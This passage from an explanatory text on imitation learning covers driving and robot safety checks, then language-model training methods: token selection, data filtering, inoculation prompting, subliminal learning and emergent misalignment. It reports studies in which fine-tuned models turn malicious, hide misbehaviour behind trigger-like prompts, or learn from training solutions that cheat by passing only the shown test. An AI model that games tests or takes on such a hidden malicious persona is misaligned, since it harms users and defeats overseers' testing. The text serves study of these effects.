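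The recordings contained no collisions, so Bansal and colleagues created artificial ones. They shifted the car by up to half a metre in the middle of a recorded path, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Some of these altered paths ran off the road or into other vehicles. Training then penalised the network for driving off the road or for predicting a position that overlapped another object. The altered examples counted for a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

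The researchers also faced a version of the copycat problem, in which a network might stop at a stop sign only if the car's recent path showed it already slowing down. They hid the past path in half of the training examples so that the network had to learn to stop from other cues. The final system drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

Four years later, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Training maximised

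expected total reward + λ × log probability of the human's actions

where λ sets the importance of imitation. The reward was deliberately simple. It penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge of the road, and ignored everything else.

Another model, trained on human labels, picked out the 10-second clips most likely to end in a collision or near miss. On the hardest 1% of these clips, the combined system hit something or left the road over 38% less often than imitation alone. It also did so less often than reinforcement learning alone, which tended to swerve and accelerate abruptly. In these tests the other road users repeated their recorded movements and couldn't react to the car, so the results provide little evidence about situations where drivers have to negotiate.

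The system learns from the reward that collisions are bad, which the recordings don't show. But the reward is the same for a gap of 2 metres as for a gap of 50, even on a motorway. Training on the reward can teach the system to avoid actions that lead to later collisions, but a comfortable following distance comes mostly from the imitation term, as do stopping at red lights and other ordinary human caution. If an engineer made λ very small to get the most out of the reward, the system would probably lose some of these habits.

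Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a similar combination in *RAD*, with a more realistic simulator. They trained a driving policy in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, penalising it for collisions and for straying from the expert's path. They also kept an imitation term so that the car would drive like a person. The policy collided about a third as often as systems trained by imitation alone.

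### When people break the rules themselves

Human drivers also speed and roll through stop signs. Plain imitation copies these habits along with the good ones. The penalties that Lu and colleagues used wouldn't discourage a rolling stop at an empty junction, because it doesn't bring the car closer to another vehicle.

Inverse constraint learning works poorly when demonstrators break rules. Scobee and Sastry's search discards any limit that even one demonstration breaks, so a single rolling stop among thousands of full ones would remove the rule about stopping. They suggest relaxing this in later work. The single-task method of Kim and colleagues is more tolerant of violations, but it only requires the learner to be as safe as the expert, so if the expert often speeds, the learner is allowed to as well.

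Some unsafe behaviour in driving systems is programmed rather than learned by imitation. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, had a programmed function that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to the recall report held by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the function worked only when the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla could switch the function off with an update.

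In other cases the cause is less clear. A recall of about 363,000 Teslas in February 2023 covered incomplete stops at stop signs and poor responses to changes in the speed limit, but it is unclear from the recall summary whether programming or training was responsible. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation after dozens of reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes. By then Tesla relied heavily on neural networks trained on human driving, so the cars may have learned these habits from people. But the cars that ran red lights probably failed to recognise the light, since people seldom drive through a light that has been red for some time.

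Engineers can delete a programmed rolling stop, but to remove a learned one they have to filter the recordings, add a penalty and train again, or prevent the car from acting on what it has learned.

### Separate checks over an imitator

The last option requires a second system that can overrule the imitator. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) built one for a simulated lunar lander, which is hard to fly because it easily tips over. Their safety layer has no information about where the pilot wants to go. If the lander gets too close to an obstacle, the layer takes over. Otherwise it compares the pilot's command with the one it would give to keep the lander safe, lets the pilot's command through if the two point in broadly the same direction, and blocks it if they don't.

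Twenty people flew the lander with and without this help. They completed 96.0% of flights safely with it and 38.5% without. The researchers then trained an imitator on the assisted flights and added the same layer to it. In the flights they show, this imitator avoided every obstacle, while an imitator without the layer couldn't get through a narrow gap.

The layer also changed the behaviour that the imitator had to copy. In the simplest environment, successful flights averaged 27 seconds with assistance and 15.5 without, and the assisted flights ended at about a third of the speed of the unassisted ones. Imitating the pilots' own style would have required recording them without assistance, which in the hardest environment sometimes produced no successful flights.

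Engineers can also learn the safety layer from people. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to build one from expert demonstrations. A layer learned this way may inherit the false limits and gaps described above, so it isn't an independent check on the same demonstrations.

Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, put checks over a household robot that learns a task from one video of a person doing it. The robot first divides the video into steps, such as opening a drawer or picking up a bottle, and notes what each step achieved and how the person moved. It then works through the steps as follows:

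1. It samples possible actions similar to the person's movement.
2. A set of networks, trained in simulation, predicts whether each action would lead to a particular kind of failure.
3. The robot takes the action with the lowest predicted risk, and a model that handles images and text judges whether the step is complete.
4. If every action looks too risky, the robot undoes its last movement and tries another way. If that keeps failing, it goes back and changes its grip.

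On seven tasks, such as loading an oven and wiping a whiteboard, 0.6% of the robot's actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2% when it explored without the checks. It completed each task in at least 40% of attempts. It never completed a task by copying the person's movements directly, with or without the checks, because its arm and hand are too different from a person's. In six of the seven tasks, the robot had to change its grip at some point to succeed.

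The checks sometimes blocked movements that would have been fine, so when the robot copied the person directly, it got further in some steps without the checks. These false alarms are acceptable given how few actions were unsafe. A more serious limitation is that the robot can undo a movement but not its consequences, such as a dropped bottle.

SafeMimic lets the robot copy what the person achieved and use the person's movements as a first guess. The robot doesn't have to learn from one video which movements are dangerous, and it couldn't, because a competent person's video contains no accidents. But the researchers chose in advance which kinds of failure to guard against: collisions of the arm or the base, joints at their limits, too much force, a lost grip and dropped objects. Someone who puts a saucepan on a hob may turn the handle inwards so that nobody knocks it off. Turning the handle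 prevents none of the listed failures, and the step counts as complete whichever way the handle points, so a robot that has to change its grip could easily leave the handle sticking out.

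## Choosing what a language model learns from human text

In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model imitates everyone whose writing its developers have collected, mostly from the web. This is behavioural cloning with many millions of demonstrators, whereas a household robot can imitate one person in one video. Few of the people who wrote the text were trying to demonstrate a task.

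Suppose the text includes a thousand answers to the customer's question about the painkiller. Some come from pharmacists, some from people who misremember the limit, and some from people who mock anyone who asks. Log loss rewards the model for predicting all of them, so it learns the correct dose, the popular wrong dose and the mocking tone, along with cues about which to expect. If the question looks like it came from a forum where people usually get the dose wrong, the best prediction is a wrong answer.

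### Copied falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models copy people's mistakes. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and finance, and some people would answer them falsely because of a misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most language tasks. This makes sense if the false answers come from the training text, because a larger model is better at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions.

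The 2021 paper TruthfulQA suggested that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) with an objective other than imitating web text was a more promising way to make models truthful than making them larger. Developers now train chatbots extensively after pretraining, so the paper's scores are a poor guide to current products. But pretraining still rewards a model for predicting a common misconception wherever people would write one.

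Researchers still use the TruthfulQA questions to check whether fine-tuning has damaged a model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered the questions as truthfully as before, but the test had missed a problem, described below.

### Style without substance

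In 2023 developers of open models were trying to catch up with ChatGPT by fine-tuning their models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this improved a model's style and how well it followed instructions, but did not close the gap in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. The crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble noticing this gap. A model can learn a chatbot's tone from a few examples because the tone is much the same in every answer, but it has to learn each fact separately.

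For problem solving, this finding is out of date. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 17,000 worked solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model's score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 48.9% to 57.0% on a coding test.

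Long solutions seem to work better than short ones mainly because they include the reasoning, with its checks and dead ends. When Li and colleagues trained a model on about 4,600 long solutions from another model, its AIME score rose to 40.0%. Training on short, tidy solutions lowered the score to 13.3%, but these came from a different source, so length may not be the whole explanation.

### Which parts of a worked solution matter

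Li and colleagues then damaged the 4,600 long solutions in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the model on each damaged set. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests.

| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers only | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
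| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

The model learned nearly as much from wrong solutions as from correct ones, but very little from solutions with their steps out of order. The model trained on shuffled steps copied the style of careful reasoning without the substance, and began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

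The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", is too strong. Replacing every digit left the model unable to do mathematics, so some of the content has to be right. Solutions with a wrong final answer may also consist mostly of sound steps. The ten-point drop on AIME 2024 from training on wrong answers amounts to only three problems, because the test has 30.

Fine-tuning on the 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics in several languages from 42.3% to 33.7%.

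Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for habits that help a model improve through reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, began at a similarly low level. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen had already often checked its work and backtracked from failed attempts, while Llama had rarely done either.

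The researchers then gave Llama some example solutions that showed four habits: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After this preparation, reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Llama did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong. With placeholder text of the same length instead, it stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

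They also tried the idea on ordinary mathematical web pages. A larger model picked out pages that showed the four habits and rewrote them as questions with reasoning and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text, Llama again matched Qwen. Pages chosen for showing few of the habits brought little improvement.

The researchers chose the four habits partly because they are easy to recognise in text. Reinforcement learning then selected among them, strengthening checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backwards became rarer when Llama had learned all four together. Using the score to decide which habits to keep was sensible in a number game, but it would work poorly for safety habits such as the pharmacist's warning about alcohol.

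### Training only on useful tokens

There is too much pretraining text to select from by hand, so selection has to be automatic. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) selects individual tokens, so a model can learn to predict the dose in a message without also learning to predict the greeting.

"Rho-1: Not All Tokens Are What You Need" tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens while a small model trained on mathematical web pages. The model already predicted 51% of the tokens well. Only 26% clearly improved, while 11% stayed hard throughout and 12% got worse. Most of the training effort therefore went into tokens from which the model learned little.

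Their method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on a small, carefully chosen set of text.
2. For each token in the main training text, subtract the reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training. The result is the token's excess loss.
3. Train only on the tokens with the highest excess loss. The model still reads the others as context.

Suppose the reference model learned from good pharmacy textbooks. The table shows how three tokens from the pharmacist's messages might fare, using invented probabilities.

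| Token | Probability from the model in training | Probability from the reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct dose | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| "Hello" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A warning the textbooks omit | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Training would use the dose and skip the greeting, as an engineer would want. It would also skip the warning, because the reference model predicts the warning no better than it predicts the greeting's wording. The method can't distinguish what is unpredictable from what the chosen text left out.

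Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 60% of the tokens and one with 7 billion parameters on 70%. The smaller model averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics and science tests, up from 21.6% when trained on every token, and the larger model averaged 66.2%, up from 55.8%. The larger model did nearly as well as another model trained on 500 billion tokens, although its own training text had only 15 billion.

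Whoever picks the reference text decides what is relevant. For mathematics, this choice seems to have done little harm, since scores rose on all nine tests. But those tests could not detect the loss of anything outside mathematics and science, such as a rare precaution.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Selecting training text can also keep a model from learning something. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) asked whether developers could remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, from the training text. Their models were too small to have such skills, so they tried to remove medical content while keeping biology content.

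The labels for medical text came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A language model picked out the medical features from written descriptions of them. Tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features counted as medical, as did neighbouring tokens with weaker activation. A small classifier then learned to predict these labels, using little enough compute to process all of the pretraining text. Training ignored the loss on medical tokens, and in one version those tokens were also replaced with a placeholder.

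With the medical tokens hidden, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

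The filtered model still answered medical questions, but badly, and one answer listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips. So Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model with hidden tokens then refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary requests. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

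One paper suggests that a filtered model learns to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. This would explain why the filtered models in that paper had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other would probably need a different method.

Filtering was fairly hard to undo. Restoring the medical ability took 13 times as much retraining text after filtering as after a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. However, Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which document filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing information. They also caution that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

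Developers choose a subject to filter out, and a classifier labels the tokens that belong to it. A token's subject is an imperfect guide to whether it teaches a dangerous skill. Warnings about a danger also tend to use the same words as instructions for causing it, so a filter for information about overdoses would probably remove a pharmacist's advice on avoiding one.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

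Filtering works best when the unwanted material has its own tokens. It works less well on a trait like a rude tone, which can run through the same sentences that state a drug's dose. In 2025 two groups arrived at a remedy, which they agreed to call inoculation prompting. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, fine-tune as usual, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

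Suppose the training messages give correct doses in a rude tone, and the model is rude only 1% of the time by default. The log loss on the rudeness is then 4.6 per message, and training reduces it by making the model ruder in general. If every prompt begins with "You are a rude pharmacist", the model might already be rude 90% of the time. The loss on the rudeness is then only 0.11, so training has little reason to make the model ruder. The prompt doesn't help the model predict the doses, so the model still learns them.

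Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both on unrelated questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it answered in English and often in capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The Spanish instruction also made the model learn capitals less strongly, though this did not happen in a smaller model.

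Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes broadly malicious. In an experiment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts prevented most of this. The model still wrote insecure code because the instruction had targeted only the malice.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on useful skills. They trained a model entirely on programming solutions that cheated by passing only the test shown in the prompt. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data. Stating this pattern in the training prompts made the model rely on it much less afterwards,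 so inoculation can also reduce causal confusion.

The losses were usually small. Most of the instructions that reduced flattery in a mathematics task also slightly lowered accuracy on it. Some models became more likely to misbehave when asked to.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that inoculation prompting, which adds only a sentence or so of text, reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75% to 90% in the training of production models.

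The engineer decides which traits are unwanted and has to know about them in advance. The wording of the instruction also matters, sometimes for no obvious reason. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing which instruction most strongly brings out the trait in the untrained model. The test was a useful guide in most of their experiments but failed for a model that didn't follow instructions.

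### When the trait comes back

Inoculation teaches a model to show the trait when a particular instruction is present, so the model still has the trait. Tan and colleagues noticed that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could make it malicious again. Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem in several datasets. Harmless instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt in form brought out the misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite.

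The red lamp on a traffic light is always at the top, so watching drivers stop doesn't show whether they are responding to its colour or its position. Similarly, the wording of an instruction always accompanies its meaning in the training data, so the data doesn't show the model which of the two to respond to.

Diluting bad data with good data has a similar effect. The model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes gave no malicious answers to the standard test questions, but when Dubiński and colleagues changed a question about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were malicious. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have missed this. Inoculation left less of this hidden misbehaviour when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, but it still left some.

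Later versions of inoculation have narrowed the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted trait, but some prompts still do. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares a "stratified" form of inoculation with the standard one, using prompts that don't ask for the trait. The stratified form produced less of the trait in all 36 comparisons, and clearly less in 33. In one experiment, the unwanted trait was writing in capitals. The model scored 90.6 out of 100 for capitals when it saw the original inoculation prompt, but 14.0 when other wording asked for them.

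*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token to mark unwanted material. Every prompt the researchers tried that contained the token made the model more misaligned. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with an English synonym often did too.

### Removing a concept inside the model

Another way to control fine-tuning is to change the model's internal activity. Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on the fact that a concept often corresponds to a direction in that activity. If h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at some point, and v is a direction of length 1 that stands for rudeness, the method replaces h with

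h′ = h − (v · h)v

This removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The same method can remove several directions. The model can't use the concept during fine-tuning, so it has to learn the examples by other means. The removal stops when training ends.

Inoculation prompting brings out the unwanted trait during training, while CAFT removes it. Riché and colleagues compared these and other methods in nine experiments where the training data showed one wanted and one unwanted trait. On average, CAFT was not among the best at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one. It did slightly better than inoculation prompting in the three experiments where a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to produce hate speech. Results varied widely between experiments, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere.

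Their own method, the inoculation adapter, is a small removable set of weights that has learned only the unwanted trait. They attach it to the model, keep it fixed while a second set of weights learns the task, and then discard it. In one test, the training answers were French text written in a cipher. The model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though this training contained no unencoded French. The simplest version of the adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did.

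An engineer using an adapter defines the unwanted trait by choosing examples of it, while one using CAFT has to find directions for it. A direction may represent more than its label suggests. If the direction labelled "poisoning" is also active when the pharmacist warns a customer about an overdose, removing it during fine-tuning could make it harder for the model to learn her warnings.

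## Unwanted traits carried by data that looks irrelevant

Filters, inoculation prompts and adapters work only if someone has recognised the unwanted trait, often by reading the training data. Two discoveries from 2025 show that data can be unsafe to train on even if it contains nothing rude or dangerous. An engineer who read such messages from the pharmacist would normally conclude that they were safe.

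### Preferences passed on through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentions them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
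2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" When the teacher favoured wolves, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the strongest result with its usual system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

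The teacher's output can also be code or written reasoning, and the trait can be misalignment instead of a favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in models that handle images as well as text.

The signal depends on the exact digits in a random-looking list of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers destroys it. An engineer looking for irrelevant features would probably pick those digits among the first, since nobody reading them could find any reference to cats.

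### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Suppose that learning to love cats changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

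Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student moves at least partly in the direction the teacher moved, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the number lists. If Δ was a small training step towards loving cats, the student also becomes slightly fonder of cats. This holds even if the lists have nothing to do with cats.

A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, K, and moves in the direction KᵀJΔ, which may be unrelated to cats.

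*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first step of training, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

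The researchers then removed the part of each training step that pointed towards digit recognition, and accuracy fell to 10%. The student still matched the three meaningless outputs just as well, so its training loss did not show whether it had learned to recognise digits.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for language models. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift because that helps it predict the numbers. Undoing this shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

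This also explains why the effect usually does not occur between different models, which represent the same concept with different directions. Shifting the model OLMo along its own direction for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with that trait had produced.

### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning often fails even between copies of the same model. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. In Qwen, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small added set. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in 12.9% when they tested it without the system prompt used in training.

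*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher had a meaningful effect in only one of four models and failed for more complex beliefs such as "AI is superior to humans". *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of subliminal learning also usually need tens of thousands of examples.

The effect still isn't safe to ignore. Kitkana and Arora trained all the weights in their digit network, so the effect isn't confined to small sets of added weights. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City and Ronald Reagan between different model families. Ordinary prose can probably carry more hints that any model can pick up than a list of numbers can.

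### When the selection carries the trait

Choosing among existing examples can also pass on a trait, which complicates selective imitation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with one preferred and one rejected. The researchers used a model to score how well each preference fitted a trait such as sycophancy, then kept 25,000 pairs. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait, even in models other than the one that scored them, although no answer had been written or altered to convey it.

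Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' stated favourite animals without using a teacher. They trained the models on lists of random numbers but left chosen numbers out of the loss, much as Rho-1 skips tokens that teach a model little. The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked best varied between models and even between training runs.

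The results from both groups show that an engineer could examine every example in a training set, find nothing wrong, and still miss the effect of how someone chose the examples. Both groups selected data to produce a trait, so their results don't show that ordinary selection produces one by accident.

### From insecure code to general malice

In the other discovery, inspecting the data reveals the problem but not its consequences. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that had security flaws and no warnings about them. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This was the original case of emergent misalignment. An engineer building a chatbot that would never write code might have thought the flaws irrelevant.

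Betley and colleagues also ran a control with identical flawed code, but in which users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers hypothesised that a harmless purpose explains the code without any need for malice, which would mean that the model in the original experiment learned the intention the code implied. Similarly, a pharmacist who gives a customer the wrong dose may be careless or malicious, but writing the same dose in a quiz for trainees is part of her job.

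Dubiński and colleagues later found that the control data could also cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on the "legitimate" requests behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were worded like the training requests, including the assurance of a legitimate purpose. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so stating a purpose removed nearly all of the effect in that model, while in GPT-4.1 part of the effect remained but did not show up on ordinary questions.

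Many other kinds of bad data have similar effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice on every subject caused more misalignment than insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch when checking data by eye.

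Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced emergent misalignment in four open models. After training on subtly harmful advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. Training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment less reliably. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which, among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, it did so only in versions specialised for coding.

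### A change of character or a matter of distance

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that became more active after training on bad advice. One, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o malicious, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

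Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful one, so strengthening the malicious character reduces the training loss. The model then also acquires that character's other views, such as its views on robbing banks. This explanation fits the control experiment, because a helpful teacher would give flawed code to a student who needed an example.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its internal activity on each test question was from its activity on the training prompts. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern.

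They also rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Across their tests, changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. A change in the model's whole character should not depend so much on format. But the evidence from steering the toxic persona is hard to dismiss, and the two accounts may be compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a character mainly in situations that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues suggest a similar idea, which they call "conditional personas".

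### Whether people's data can do the same

The teachers in subliminal learning were models, and models also wrote nearly all the data known to cause emergent misalignment. The theorem about subliminal learning assumes that teacher and student share starting weights, so it can't apply to a human demonstrator. It gives no reason to expect, for example, that the way a driver taps the steering wheel would pass on her political views.

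In direct tests, fine-tuning on human writing has so far produced little emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several human-written datasets, including poor answers to mathematics questions. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also incoherent. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

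To find human writing more likely to cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment. These documents featured villains, domination and mockery. The table shows the highest misalignment rates they measured after training on different forms of this material.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
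|---|---|---|
| Human documents, tidied up and paired with a question | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote from the same documents | 10.8% | 5.0% |

The model-written version was clearly more harmful, but it is unclear whether this was because of its phrasing or because it read more like a normal answer to a question. When the researchers started from random documents instead, the model-written answers caused less misalignment, so the human content did contribute.

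A short round of fine-tuning also tests only a narrow case. Models learn about villains in pretraining, largely from human writing, and fine-tuning on a few harmless details may be enough to make a model act like one. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. A model trained on it said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same format as those answers.

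The details need not point to a particular person. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to use obsolete bird names from a book published in 1838 when asked to name a species. It then adopted a nineteenth-century persona on other subjects. The names came from a human author, and there was nothing wrong with any of them.

Human data can therefore carry a trait that the model already associates with the data's visible details. If the pharmacist's formal phrasing is typical of careful professionals, it may help a model infer that she is careful. Rewriting her messages in the style of an internet forum, without changing any doses, might weaken that inference, but nobody appears to have tested this.

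### What tests on the trained model add

Reading the training data can reveal a poisonous recipe or a wrong dose, but it can't show that the rest is irrelevant. The same list of numbers may change a copy of the model that generated it and leave a different model unaffected. The effect also depends on the other training examples. Clarke and colleagues found that some examples had almost no effect alone but passed on a trait when combined with similar, harmless examples. They attribute this to the harmless examples helping the model learn which cue goes with the trait. Testing each part of a dataset separately could therefore miss effects that the parts have only in combination.

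Testing the trained model gives more direct evidence, as long as the tests include the right situations. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When they told it to write its answers in a Python template, the figure was 25%. Li and colleagues' distance measure could help testers choose questions, because it identifies before training which ones are most likely to reveal a problem.

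Tests of a model's internal activity can give an earlier warning than tests of its behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while behavioural tests still found no misalignment. But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, a method for finding hidden traits by recovering a written prompt from the training data. On the selected preference pairs, it recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait.

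The most direct way to test whether a specific feature matters is to train one copy of the model on data with the feature and another on data without it, then compare them. If the pharmacist's greeting is irrelevant, both copies should give the correct dose and mention alcohol equally often, including in unusual conversations. They need to start from the model the engineer plans to use and train on all the other data it will receive, because the result could differ with another model or data mixture.

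## What happens to the features left out

Training two copies of a model, one with a feature and one without it, tests only features that an engineer has thought of. Selective imitation also leaves out features that nobody has considered, and some of these may matter. Suppose the true reward has two parts:

R = w · φ + vψ

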